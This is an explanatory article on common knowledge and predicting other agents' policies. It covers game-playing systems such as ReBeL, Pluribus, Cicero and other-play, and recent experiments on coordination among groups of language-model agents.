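In another example, A and B have to agree on a number. A starts with 0 and B with 1, and they exchange these values over a reliable channel, so both values are common knowledge. A then chooses the smaller one without announcing its choice. Sierra Miranda and Studer prove that the result is common knowledge if and only if this strategy is common knowledge. If B knows the strategy but A doesn't know that B knows it, B knows the result, but A doesn't know that B knows it. A gap at any higher level of knowledge about the strategy also prevents the result from being common knowledge.

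The example has only two agents, but adding a third wouldn't remove this requirement, because anything that is common knowledge among three agents is also common knowledge between any two of them.

### Published code

Halpern and Moses mention that people can come to have common knowledge by witnessing an event together or by belonging to a community, such as licensed drivers, whose members all know what a red light means. For computers, the equivalent of belonging to a community is having information that designers put into every machine before it joins the system. This information can be common knowledge even if the machines' clocks are imprecise, because the theorem about imprecise clocks rules out only new common knowledge.

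Designers could therefore install the source code of A, B and C in all three robots before switching them on, along with the information that all three robots have it. The robots' policies would then be common knowledge. If the designers instead published the code on a website later, each robot would find it at a different time, and publishing it would have the same limits as sending any other message.

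Even if the policies are common knowledge, the actions may not be. If C's code makes it turn left with probability 0.7, using its own random numbers, only C sees the result. The others can still have an accurate predictive model of C, because the correct prediction is 0.7. A's prediction of B's and C's joint actions also depends on whether B and C draw their random numbers independently.

Private information causes more difficulty. Suppose the published code makes C's turn depend on the lamp in the loading bay, which A can see and B can't. C's policy is then common knowledge, but B doesn't know what A predicts. If an agent acts on a long set of private instructions, its behavior depends on many details the others can't see, so they may learn little from its published code about what it will do next.

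Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge also leaves out computational limits. An agent counts as knowing everything that follows from its information, even what it could never work out. For example, if the published programs all simulate one another, having the code isn't enough for the agents to work out what any of the programs will do.

The agents may also doubt that the others are running the published version. Suppose each of three agents knows its own version and thinks each of the others has an independent 2 per cent chance of running a different one. If all three are in fact running the published version, each is about 96 per cent sure that the other two are, so it is common 0.96-belief that all three are running it. In a group of ten, the figure falls to about 0.83.

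Updates make this worse, because while an update to C is spreading, A may predict C from the new code and B from the old. Halpern and Moses describe a similar problem in distributed databases, where different sites record the same transaction at slightly different times and so briefly hold inconsistent histories. The designers could tell all the agents in advance to treat the new version as current from midnight on their own clocks, which would limit the period of inconsistency to the difference between the clocks. But an agent that never received the notice would keep predicting C from the old code, and the others might not know this.

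## How do game-playing systems use shared knowledge of policies?

Several game-playing systems from 2018 to 2022 relied on common knowledge of policies, at least during training. Their designers could provide this knowledge because they wrote every player's program. With it, every player can draw the same conclusions about hidden cards from a public action.

### Public belief states

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a game in which two players each have one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. Suppose we change the rules so that only a referee sees the cards. On its turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each card it might have. The referee then chooses an action at random, using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Both players hear the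 announcement and see the action, so they can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of that player's possible cards, and they get the same result.

If the players' policies are common knowledge, nobody learns anything new from the announcements, so the two games are strategically the same. A public belief state consists of the public information and the distribution over private information that everyone can compute from it. In this game, the distribution has 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might have.

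Here is an example with three players. A, B and C each draw one card from a deck of three, numbered 1, 2 and 3. It is common knowledge that A always raises with the 3, raises half the time with the 2, and never raises with the 1. The six possible deals are equally likely, so A raises with probability 1/2 overall. If A raises, Bayes' rule gives

*P*(deal | raise) = *P*(raise | A's card) × *P*(deal) / *P*(raise).

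For a deal in which A has the 3, this is (1 × 1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3.

| A's card | B's card | C's card | Probability that A raises | Public belief after the raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The public belief differs from each player's own belief, because each player also knows its own card. Suppose A has the 3, B the 1 and C the 2. Only two deals with positive probability give B the 1, and B thinks A has the 3 with probability 2/3. C is certain that A has the 3, so C can work out that B has the 1 and knows B's prediction. B doesn't know C's prediction, because that depends on whether C has the 2 or the 3. But the prediction each player would make with each card is common knowledge.

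Suppose C can now challenge A. C gains 3 if its card is higher than A's and loses 1 if it is lower, and it is common knowledge that C challenges only if it expects to gain. C knows it would lose, so it doesn't challenge. B infers that C doesn't have the 3, so A must have it, and B now knows every card.

### One player with a wrong model

Suppose the cards are the same but C has a wrong model of A. C thinks that A always raises with the 3, bluffs half the time with the 1, and never raises with the 2. After A raises, C therefore believes that A has the 3 with probability 2/3 and the 1 with probability 1/3. A challenge seems to C to be worth 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3, so C challenges.

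B's model of A's policy is correct, and B assumes that C has the same model. If C did, C would challenge only with the 3, so when C challenges, B becomes certain that C has the 3 and A has the 2. Both beliefs are false, because A has the 3. A knows that C can't have it, so A's model gives the challenge a probability of zero, and A can't use Bayes' rule to update its beliefs.

In a game between only A and C, C's mistake would affect only what A and C believe about each other. When B also plays, the mistake gives B a false belief about A too, even though B has the right model of A's policy.

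### Copies of one program

The Bayesian Action Decoder avoids this problem because all the players run the same program. Foerster, Song and colleagues designed it for cooperative games and tested it on Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards but their own (*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2018).

The program works like a coach who sees only public information. On each turn, the coach gives the acting player an instruction for every set of cards they might see, and the player follows the one that applies. Everyone knows all the instructions, so when the player acts, everyone can rule out the sets of cards that called for a different action. The remaining sets keep their relative probabilities. When the coach tries random instructions during training, all the players use the same random seed so that they get the same instructions. Because they share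 the instructions, the players don't have to model one another's beliefs about beliefs.

A two-player game starts with about 6.2 × 10¹³ possible pairs of hands, too many to track exactly. The program instead keeps a separate distribution for each card and estimates the updates from samples. This makes the beliefs less accurate, but the players can still hold the same beliefs if they all make the same approximations.

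In 100,000 two-player games of Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, the program averaged 24.174 and got a perfect score 58.6 per cent of the time. A neural network without the Bayesian update averaged 23.919 and got a perfect score 47.5 per cent of the time. About 40 per cent of the program's information about the cards came from conventions rather than from card counts and the literal content of hints. For example, a hint about red or yellow cards meant that the partner's newest card was safe to play, and the partner played that card next more than 80 per cent of the time.

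These results show how useful a shared model can be, but the designers guaranteed that both players had the same model by giving them the same program. They left games with more than two players to future work.

### What pairs know and the group does not

With three agents, two may have common knowledge that the third doesn't share. *Multi-Agent Common Knowledge Reinforcement Learning* (Schroeder de Witt, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with agents that can see only part of their surroundings. Suppose robots A and B can see each other, and C can see both, but neither can see C. If the robots know one another's fields of view, A's and B's positions are common knowledge between A and B. C also knows where they are, but they don't know that it does.

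The method uses a hierarchy of policies. For three agents, a group policy chooses two of them as a pair, using only what all three commonly know. The pair's policy then uses what those two commonly know to either choose a joint action for them or let each act on its own information. The remaining agent acts alone. Each agent can work out its own part without messages because every policy it runs uses only information it has.

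Splitting into pairs can therefore give agents more to coordinate on, but the number of possible pairings grows quickly with the size of the group. Eleven agents can be paired in 10,395 ways, so a version of the method for larger groups considers only a random selection of pairings.

If their sensors are unreliable, A and B may each be wrong about what they commonly know, and so compute different probabilities for their joint action. A shared random number reduces the risk of a mismatch. Suppose A computes a probability of 0.7 for plan 1 and B computes 0.6, with plan 2 as the only alternative. If each drew its own random number, they would choose different plans 46 per cent of the time. If both use the same number between 0 and 1, and each chooses plan 1 when the number is below its own probability, they differ only when the number is between 0.6 and 0.7, which happens 10 per cent of the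 time. Adding a third agent with a probability of 0.5 would raise the group's mismatch rate to 20 per cent.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested the method on battles in the video game StarCraft II, with teams of three, five and eight units. It learned faster than the three methods they compared it with, and its final results were similar to those of QMIX, the best of these at the time. When a pair had a lot of common knowledge, its policy nearly always chose a joint action instead of letting the agents act separately. These results are good evidence that common knowledge within pairs helps teams of three or more. But the common knowledge in the tests was mostly about what the units could see. The team trained together, so common knowledge of the policies was built in.

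### Opponents with unknown policies

Brown and colleagues' system, ReBeL, assumes common knowledge of policies while it trains by playing against itself, which lets it compute the public belief state exactly. They mention one argument for this assumption, that an opponent who played the system repeatedly would eventually work out its policy. But a real poker opponent won't reveal its own policy, so the true public belief state is unknown when ReBeL plays against one.

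If ReBeL simply played the best response to its own prediction, an opponent could exploit it. Consider a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 points from the loser if either player chose scissors, and 1 point otherwise. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock and paper with probability 0.4 each and scissors with probability 0.2. Suppose a program slightly miscalculates and predicts that its opponent will choose rock with probability 0.401, paper with 0.4 and scissors with 0.199. Paper then seems best, with an expected gain of 0.401 − 2 × 0.199 = 0.003. But if the program always chooses paper, an opponent who knows this can choose scissors and win 2 points every time.

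ReBeL's search repeatedly updates its estimate of both players' policies. During play, it picks one of these updates at random and acts as if everyone were following the resulting policies. In rock-paper-scissors, the policy it picks may always choose rock, but over many games ReBeL chooses each action about as often as it would in equilibrium. Brown and colleagues prove that, with accurate enough training, this method approximates a Nash equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, even without access to the opponent's policy.

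In such games, an equilibrium strategy doesn't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, unless the rules favour one side. ReBeL therefore doesn't need an accurate model of its opponent. It beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, by an average of 0.165 big blinds (compulsory bets) per hand over 7,500 hands of two-player poker, with a standard deviation of 0.069. The result is evidence that ReBeL played well, but not that ReBeL and Kim predicted each other correctly.

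With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer gives this protection. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* illustrates this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player chooses a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing of the players around the ring is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

Suppose three players choose points on a clock face. A's computer finds the equilibrium at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock, B's finds 1, 5 and 9, and C's finds 2, 6 and 10. If A goes to 12, B to 5 and C to 10, each plays its part in a different equilibrium, but C is only two hours from A and five from B. This can't happen in two-player zero-sum games, because any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other.

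Brown and Sandholm's system Pluribus, which played six-player poker in 2019, didn't aim for an equilibrium. It first spent eight days on one server computing a strategy for the whole game by playing against itself, using a no-regret method. During play, it searched for better actions in the situations it faced. To allow for players changing their behaviour later in the hand, the search let each player choose among four strategies: the original one and versions more inclined to fold, call or raise.

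Pluribus estimated the other players' hands as if they were following the strategies it had computed, and it didn't adapt to how they actually played. In 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, it won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. In another 10,000 hands, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional at a time and won an average of 0.032, with a standard error of 0.015.

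Both results were statistically significant, and the professionals apparently found no weakness they could exploit. But Pluribus could win with an inaccurate model of the professionals, as long as its own play was hard to exploit. Even the copies of Pluribus lacked common knowledge of their shared policy, because they didn't know they were playing against copies.

### Predicting how people play

An inaccurate model does more harm when players need one another's help. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that a program that learned only by playing against itself did very well in two-player versions but badly against several people, because it didn't play as human allies expected. Their 2022 system, Cicero, therefore tried to predict how people play.

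Cicero started from a model that imitated human players, based on records of 125,261 games. A pure imitation model is unreliable, partly because it can pick up accidental patterns in what people say and do. Cicero therefore assumed that each player also cares about winning, and chooses a policy *π* to maximise

*u*(*π*) − *λD*(*π*, *τ*),

where *u* is the policy's expected value given the other players' policies, *τ* is the imitation model's prediction, and *D* measures how far *π* departs from *τ*. The number *λ* determines how closely the prediction follows the imitation model. With the other players' policies held fixed, the probability of each action is proportional to *τ* × *e*^(*value*/*λ*).

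For example, suppose people in Austria's position attack 20 per cent of the time and otherwise hold, and attacking is worth 1 more than holding. If *λ* is 1, the predicted probability of an attack is 0.2*e* / (0.2*e* + 0.8), or about 0.40. If *λ* is 0.2, the probability is about 0.97.

Because conversations are private, each player has different information. If Cicero and an ally plan to attack Austria, Cicero shouldn't predict Austria's move as if Austria had heard them. It therefore predicted each player separately, using only the messages between itself and that player. The six resulting predictions treated the other players' actions as independent, even though those players could be making plans together that Cicero couldn't see.

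To allow for this, Cicero sampled 1,000 combinations of the others' actions and used a model of how players' actions are usually correlated to give more weight to combinations whose actions tend to occur together. Suppose Cicero predicts that B and C will each attack with probability 0.6. If they act independently, the probability of a joint attack is 0.36. Suppose also that, in the correlation model, each attacks half the time and they do the same thing 80 per cent of the time. Independent players would do the same thing only 50 per cent of the time, so combinations in which B and C match get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the others get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. After this adjustment, the probability of a joint attack is about 0.56.

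Cicero played 40 games in an online league and averaged 25.8 per cent of the available score, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents. It did this without common knowledge of policies, since its opponents didn't know that one of the players was a program. Its score suggests that its predictions were useful, but doesn't measure how accurate they were or whether they agreed with the other players' predictions.

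### Partners trained apart

Programs that coordinate almost perfectly with their training partners may fail with programs trained separately by the same method. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain why with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, each gets a reward of 1 for any of nine levers, or 0.9 for the tenth. Players who train together settle on one of the nine better levers and get 1 every time. But nothing distinguishes those nine from each other, so two players trained separately will probably settle on different ones. They match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. If three players all had to match, they would do so one time in 81.

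Other-play trains a program to do well with partners that may have settled such arbitrary choices differently. In each training game, the levers get new labels at random for each player, in a way that leaves the rewards unchanged. The aim is to maximise

E[*J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂))],

where *J* is the expected reward when the players use policies *π*₁ and *π*₂, and *φ* is a random relabelling. A player can't rely on its partner to pick any particular one of the nine equal levers, so it learns to choose the 0.9 lever. Two players trained separately in this way get 0.9 every time, and so would three.

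Hu and colleagues relabelled the card colours in Hanabi. They trained twelve programs with each method, varying the random seed and the neural network's design. The auxiliary task in the table was to predict which cards were safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Average score with training partner | Average score with separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
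| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With auxiliary task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods perform almost identically when programs play with their training partners. With other partners, ordinary self-play fails badly because the programs have learned incompatible conventions. In one pair, a program gave a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". An other-play program also did better with people, averaging 15.75 with twenty members of a board game club, compared with 9.15 for a self-play program.

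Other-play doesn't remove every private convention. One program used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works however the colours are relabelled. The designers also have to identify the game's symmetries beforehand. And the method works best if all the designers have agreed to use it, so it replaces common knowledge of policies with an agreement about how to train them. Hu and colleagues tested it only with pairs of players.

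*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) describes another approach, which prevents a program from reading hidden meanings into its partners' actions. At each step, the program learns to act as if all past actions came from a fixed policy and all future actions will come from the policy it is learning. If the fixed policy is completely random, an action reveals nothing about why a player chose it. In Hanabi, a hint about blue cards would then show only which cards are blue.

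The method is for cooperative games, but the three-card game shows how it affects beliefs. If B and C treat A's raise as random, all six deals remain equally likely under the public belief. B, who has the 1, thinks A is equally likely to have the 2 or the 3, and C's challenge doesn't change this. B can no longer work out A's and C's cards, but C's wrong model of A can't mislead B. B and C have the same public belief, although it leaves out the information in A's actual policy.

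Off-belief learning converges to a single policy, so programs trained separately should end up with the same one. Designers can then recover some of the lost information by training again with the learned policy in place of the random one, and they can repeat this as often as they like. Each round lets the programs infer more from one another's actions, but they must all have gone through the same number of rounds. If B has gone through two and C only one, B may again infer too much from C's actions.

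## How well do language-model agents predict one another in groups?

Unlike the designers of those game-playing systems, a developer who assembles a group of language-model agents usually can't decide what each agent knows about the others' policies. A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and each agent is a running copy with its own prompt, which contains its instructions and whatever else it has read. Nobody has written down an agent's policy, so the other agents have to guess how it will behave.

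Researchers have recently tested groups of language-model agents in small games. They mostly measured whether the group succeeded, but a group can succeed even when its members don't predict one another well.

### Guessing how deeply others reason

In a standard game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. With two players, neither needs to predict the other, because two thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number, so 0 can't lose. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) points out that no such safe choice exists with three or more players.

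A player who doesn't reason about the others guesses 50 on average. A player who expects guesses of 50 chooses 33, which is two thirds of 50, one who expects 33 chooses 22, and one who expects 22 chooses 15. These figures ignore the effect of a player's own guess on the average, which is small in a large group, but A should allow for it when playing against only B and C. If B and C guess *b* and *c*, A hits two thirds of the average exactly by guessing 2(*b* + *c*)/7.

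| A's prediction for B and C | A's guess that hits the target | Result if A guesses 0 instead |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 33 | 23.7 | C wins |
| 33 and 22 | 15.7 | C wins |
| 22 and 15 | 10.6 | C wins |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |

A can win without being exact, since any whole number from 8 to 32 beats 50 and 33. But 0, the only guess left if everyone's rationality is common knowledge, loses in the first three rows.

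In a larger group, A may expect the others to reason to different depths. The formula in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) averages the guesses expected at each depth, weighted by how common A believes that depth to be, and takes two thirds of the result. If A thinks half the group will guess 50 and half will guess 33, A should guess about 28.

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the game 50 times under each of three descriptions of their opponents. For the 21 models that clearly distinguished between opponents, the median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AI models. Describing the opponents as "AI models like you" lowered the mean guess from 5.4 to 3.7. Kim interprets these results as a sign that the models are self-aware and believe they are more rational than other AIs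 and much more rational than people.

However, the models had no actual opponents. Kim never combined their guesses into a game, so the experiment shows what they assumed about others but not whether they were right. A rough check suggests that many were wrong. Using Kim's mean for the 21 models and the medians for the other seven, the 28 models' guesses against other AIs average about 9, which would make the target about 6. The thirteen models that usually guessed 0 would lose to any that guessed 6.

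A guess of 0 also doesn't prove that a model reasoned deeply. GPT-4.1-nano typically guessed 0 even against humans, and a model may have learned from its training text that 0 is the textbook answer. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) argues more broadly that in many games, you can't tell from an action how many steps of reasoning led to it.

### Copies that have to act differently

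An agent that knows the others are copies of itself can try to predict them by asking what it would do in their place. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. They told each agent only that the others were running the same model, and each agent acted once, without exchanging messages. They scored each group from −1 for the worst possible joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 meaning that the group did as well as in the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium.

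Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the Nash benchmark in almost all the two-player games, and Gemini scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of game. The other eleven were smaller models that anyone can download. Many of them did fairly well in games that rewarded players for choosing the same action, but several scored below −0.5 in games that rewarded choosing different ones.

The eleven smaller models also played in two teams of two or three, making four to six agents per game. With two actions available, all eleven beat the benchmark in games where each team had to reach a target number, scoring from 0.06 to 0.59. Eight fell below the benchmark in games about matching the other team, sharing a congested resource or relying on one agent's effort. With three actions, nearly all the scores were below zero and the best was 0.24.

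Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that an agent with one partner only has to match one other reasoner, while an agent in a team has to consider every way its teammates might split their choices. This is plausible, since the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of agents and actions. But the two strongest models never played the team games because running them cost too much. The team games had different rules from the two-player ones, and each ran only eight or nine times. The agents reported the probabilities of their own actions, not what they expected from the others, so the scores measure only successful coordination.

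Copies would have trouble acting differently even if they predicted one another perfectly. One example is a game in which agents independently decide whether to go to a bar, with the payoffs from *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026). Each agent that goes gets 10 if fewer than 70 per cent of the agents go, and −2 otherwise. Each agent that stays home gets 1.

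Suppose A, B and C are copies with the same prompt. Two of them can go safely, but not all three. If each is certain that the other two will go, all three stay home. If each is certain that one of the others will stay home, all three go. In both cases the shared prediction is wrong. It can be right only if the copies randomise. Let *q* be the probability that each one goes. The bar is then overcrowded for A if B and C both go, so A is indifferent when

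10(1 − *q*²) − 2*q*² = 1,

which gives *q* = √(3/4), or about 0.87. All three copies now have accurate predictions, and each expects a payoff of exactly 1, the same as from staying home. If two went and one stayed home, they would get 21 between them instead of 3. For that, the copies need something to tell them apart, such as a number in each prompt and a rule that number 3 stays home.

Language-model agents don't seem to have overcome this difficulty. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) tested them in a game of this kind, and they coordinated no better than humans or simple baselines.

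### Guesses that have to add up

In another game, each agent names a number from 0 to 50, and the group tries to make the sum equal a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

Suppose three copies of an agent must make guesses that add up to 50, and all search by halving the remaining range. They each guess 25, which gives 75 and is too high. They then try 12, 18, 15 and 16, and finally 17, which gives 51. They can never reach 50 this way, because three equal whole numbers add up to a multiple of 3. One of them would have to predict that the other two would move to 17, and stay at 16 itself.

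Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, ran this game with groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1. The agents didn't know the group's size or one another's guesses. Each of three conditions had 200 groups. One had only the basic instructions, one gave every agent a persona, and one added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

With the added instruction, the agents took more distinct roles, and it became possible to predict the group's next error from three agents' current guesses. Three agents usually gave no more information than the best pair among them, so the link between their guesses was mostly pairwise. The success rate didn't differ significantly between the three conditions, and an estimate of the instruction's indirect benefit narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). Riedl also tried four other models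 and reports that the stronger ones succeeded more often with personas and the added instruction.

Some agents wrote down predictions as they reasoned. One predicted that others might choose 4 or 5, and someone else 7 or 8, so it chose 6. Riedl quotes these predictions as illustrations and didn't score them, so it is unclear whether the instruction made predictions more accurate.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared models with people in the same game, using groups of 2 to 17. In half the games, players also learned how far the sum was from the target. The table shows the average number of rounds in those games, counting unsolved games as 15. The groups of copies were prompted to reason step by step.

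| Players | 2–3 in group | 4–7 in group | 10–17 in group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.3 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| Copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| Copies of Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 14.8 |
| Different models together | 13.8 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The models tended to overreact. On average, they corrected about 139 per cent of the error in the next round, while human groups corrected about 77 per cent. The last step is especially hard because if the sum is 1 too low and three agents each add 1, it becomes 2 too high. Even if each agent adds 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise stays put, exactly one moves only 44 per cent of the time.

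People partly avoided this problem by not changing their numbers. In the largest groups, 19 per cent of them kept the same number for a whole game, which no model ever did. Someone who never changes number is easy to predict and leaves the others with fewer teammates whose changes they must allow for. Maini and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-14B to change its number less often. The groups that solved the most games generally used intermediate versions, which kept the same number some of the time. The training rewarded the model for keeping its number for a coherent reason, but did not reward accurate predictions, so it probably helped by making the agents easier to predict.

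### Agreement without much prediction

A group can agree on a convention even if its members don't know the group exists. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly drew two agents at random from populations of 24 copies of a language model, and rewarded them if they chose the same letter from a list of ten. Each agent was prompted to predict a player's next move from its last five encounters, and the prediction counted as the agent's own choice. The prompt didn't mention a wider population.

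In tests by Ashery and colleagues, all four models settled on a single letter, three of them by about the fifteenth round, and populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Once everyone used the same letter, every prediction was correct. But a simple rule could account for much of this. In one test with two letters, agents repeated a choice 99.4 per cent of the time after it succeeded and switched 97.3 per cent of the time after it failed. The agents accurately predicted the play that actually occurred, but they did not know one another's predictions. The convention changed when the researchers added enough agents that always used a different letter.

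Copies can also match without any experience of one another. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked the models to pick an answer, to guess what someone else would pick, or to coordinate with someone else. They calculated how often two randomly chosen respondents would match.

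The models matched more often than people when they just picked an answer. Their advantage shrank when the task was to guess or coordinate, and people did clearly better at those tasks on the Nottingham questions. This suggests that the models matched mainly because they had similar preferences rather than because they predicted one another. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list, although the experimenters had shuffled the order.

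Results for pairs also make coordination look easier than it is for groups of three. If 70 per cent of respondents choose one answer and the rest all choose another, two respondents picked at random match 58 per cent of the time, but three match only 37 per cent.

### Is a shared model a common prior?

Copies of one model are an obvious candidate for a common prior because they have the same trained parameters, which assign a probability to every continuation of every text. We could treat those parameters as the prior and each agent's prompt as its private information. A and B could then make different predictions about C only if they had read different text.

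However, a prompt such as "You are a cautious negotiator" may change what A predicts C will do, even though it gives A no evidence about C. With a common prior, only evidence could change that prediction. The model would also have to update on evidence as Bayes' rule requires, which training doesn't guarantee.

Some evidence suggests that models predict models like themselves better than other models do. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work by Binder and colleagues, who trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts. These models did better than other models trained to predict the same responses, which Binder and colleagues attributed to the models' privileged access to their own workings. Other researchers found that models are generally better at predicting similar models, and that self-prediction has no advantage beyond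 this. Either explanation would give copies some advantage in predicting one another. But the predicting model in these tests could read the prompt, whereas an agent in a group often can't see what the others have read.

Knowing that the others are copies also doesn't lead to one consistent prediction. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) describes a game in which players contribute to a shared pot. In one two-player study, telling models that they were playing against themselves made most of them contribute less if their instructions favoured the group and more if their instructions were selfish. Groups of four copies also behaved differently when they had this information. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports a prisoner's dilemma in which agents were told how similar the other player was to them. The effect varied drastically among nine models, and some cooperated much less when the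 prompt described the same comparison in terms of differences instead of similarities.

Personas and random sampling also make copies less alike. In Riedl's experiment, personas gave the ten copies of GPT-4.1 more stable differences. In preliminary tests with 3 to 15 agents, groups succeeded more often when the randomness setting was higher, and each extra agent reduced the odds of success by about 8 per cent.

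### Models from different developers

Models from different developers may also have similar beliefs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, even with different developers and designs.

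If three forecasts have equally large errors with a correlation of 0.77, averaging them reduces the variance of the error by only about 15 per cent. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction would be about 53 per cent. So A, B and C may agree about a fourth agent and all be wrong in the same way.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, warn against reading too much into similar outputs. They re-examined claims about models' open-ended writing and found that much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt. Some similarity remained after they accounted for this, but using different prompts reliably made the answers more varied. Their work doesn't concern forecasts, so it doesn't explain away the correlated errors.

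Any beliefs these models share aren't enough for reliable coordination. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) used a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating but anyone who cooperates alone does badly. Agents from four model families never coordinated when they couldn't send messages. When some agents came from the same family, the cooperation rate was 52.2 per cent, a result the paper tentatively attributes to shared patterns of behaviour. One-word messages greatly increased cooperation in the four-family group.

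In Maini and colleagues' experiment, groups of different models made more varied guesses than groups of copies of one model, but this didn't help them reach the target. Small mixed groups took longer than small groups of any single model when told the size of the error, and performed about as well when told only "too high" or "too low". Variety helps only if the agents can predict how their different guesses will combine.

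*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that most models cooperate at least as much with copies of themselves as with other models. An agent that predicts a stranger's behavior from how it would treat a copy of itself may therefore expect too much cooperation.

### What does B expect C to do?

None of these experiments tested whether A knows what B predicts about C. A few others come closer.

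*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts a board game for three players. Alice gives hints about a secret code to Bob, her partner, while Eve tries to work out the code from the same hints. Alice and Bob share four keywords that Eve can't see. To play as well as possible, Bob has to consider what Alice believes about Eve's beliefs, because Alice chooses her hints partly to mislead Eve.

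In a three-agent game, Alice must predict Eve's guess, and the test scores her prediction against Eve's actual guess. In another test, Eve sees the keywords and must say what a second interceptor who had not seen them would think they were. Newer reasoning models did significantly worse than older models on these tests. The tests do not ask Bob what Alice expects Eve to guess.

The same work shows how much partners can gain from a shared model. Simple programs that chose hints using a table of word associations coordinated very well with partners that used the same table. When the partners used different tables and could choose from a wide range of hints, misunderstandings ended most games.

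*LLM-Hanabi* (2025) tests predictions about another agent's interpretation. A player who gives a hint predicts how the recipient will understand it, and a language model judges how well the prediction matches the recipient's own account. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62 out of 100 for understanding hints but only 21 for predicting how others would understand them. The test covers only the two players involved in the hint, so it doesn't measure whether either knows what the other expects from a third player. *MultiMind* (2025), a system for the party game Werewolf, represents how much each player suspects every other player. This includes what player B believes about player C's secret role, but not what B expects C to do.

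| Experiment | What the researchers scored | Property measured |
|---|---|---|
| Kim | Guesses against imagined opponents | Assumptions about others, with no check of accuracy |
| Sinishaw and colleagues | Joint payoffs | Successful coordination |
| Riedl | Success and patterns in the guesses | Successful coordination |
| Maini and colleagues | Rounds needed to reach the target | Successful coordination |
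| Ashery and colleagues | Matching letters | Agreement, and accurate prediction once a convention forms |
| Aharon and colleagues | Matching answers | Agreement |
| Lupu and colleagues | Alice's predictions of Eve's guesses | Accurate prediction |

### What this means for designers

An experimenter could fairly easily add a direct test to any of these games. Before each round, the experimenter could privately ask A how likely C is to turn left, and what probability B would give. Suppose A says 0.4 and predicts that B will say 0.7, but B also says 0.4. A and B agree about C, but A doesn't know it. Their success in the game might never reveal this. The experimenter would also need to ask for A's joint prediction of B and C.

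If agent B reads agent A's forecast before making its own, and agent C reads both, three matching forecasts may contain little more information than one. Collecting the forecasts before the agents see one another's would prevent this copying, but not the errors the models already share. When agents have to do different things, assigning roles is safer than relying on copies of a model to choose different ones. Designers should also test the mix of models and the group size they plan to use, since good results for pairs of copies may not hold for other groups.

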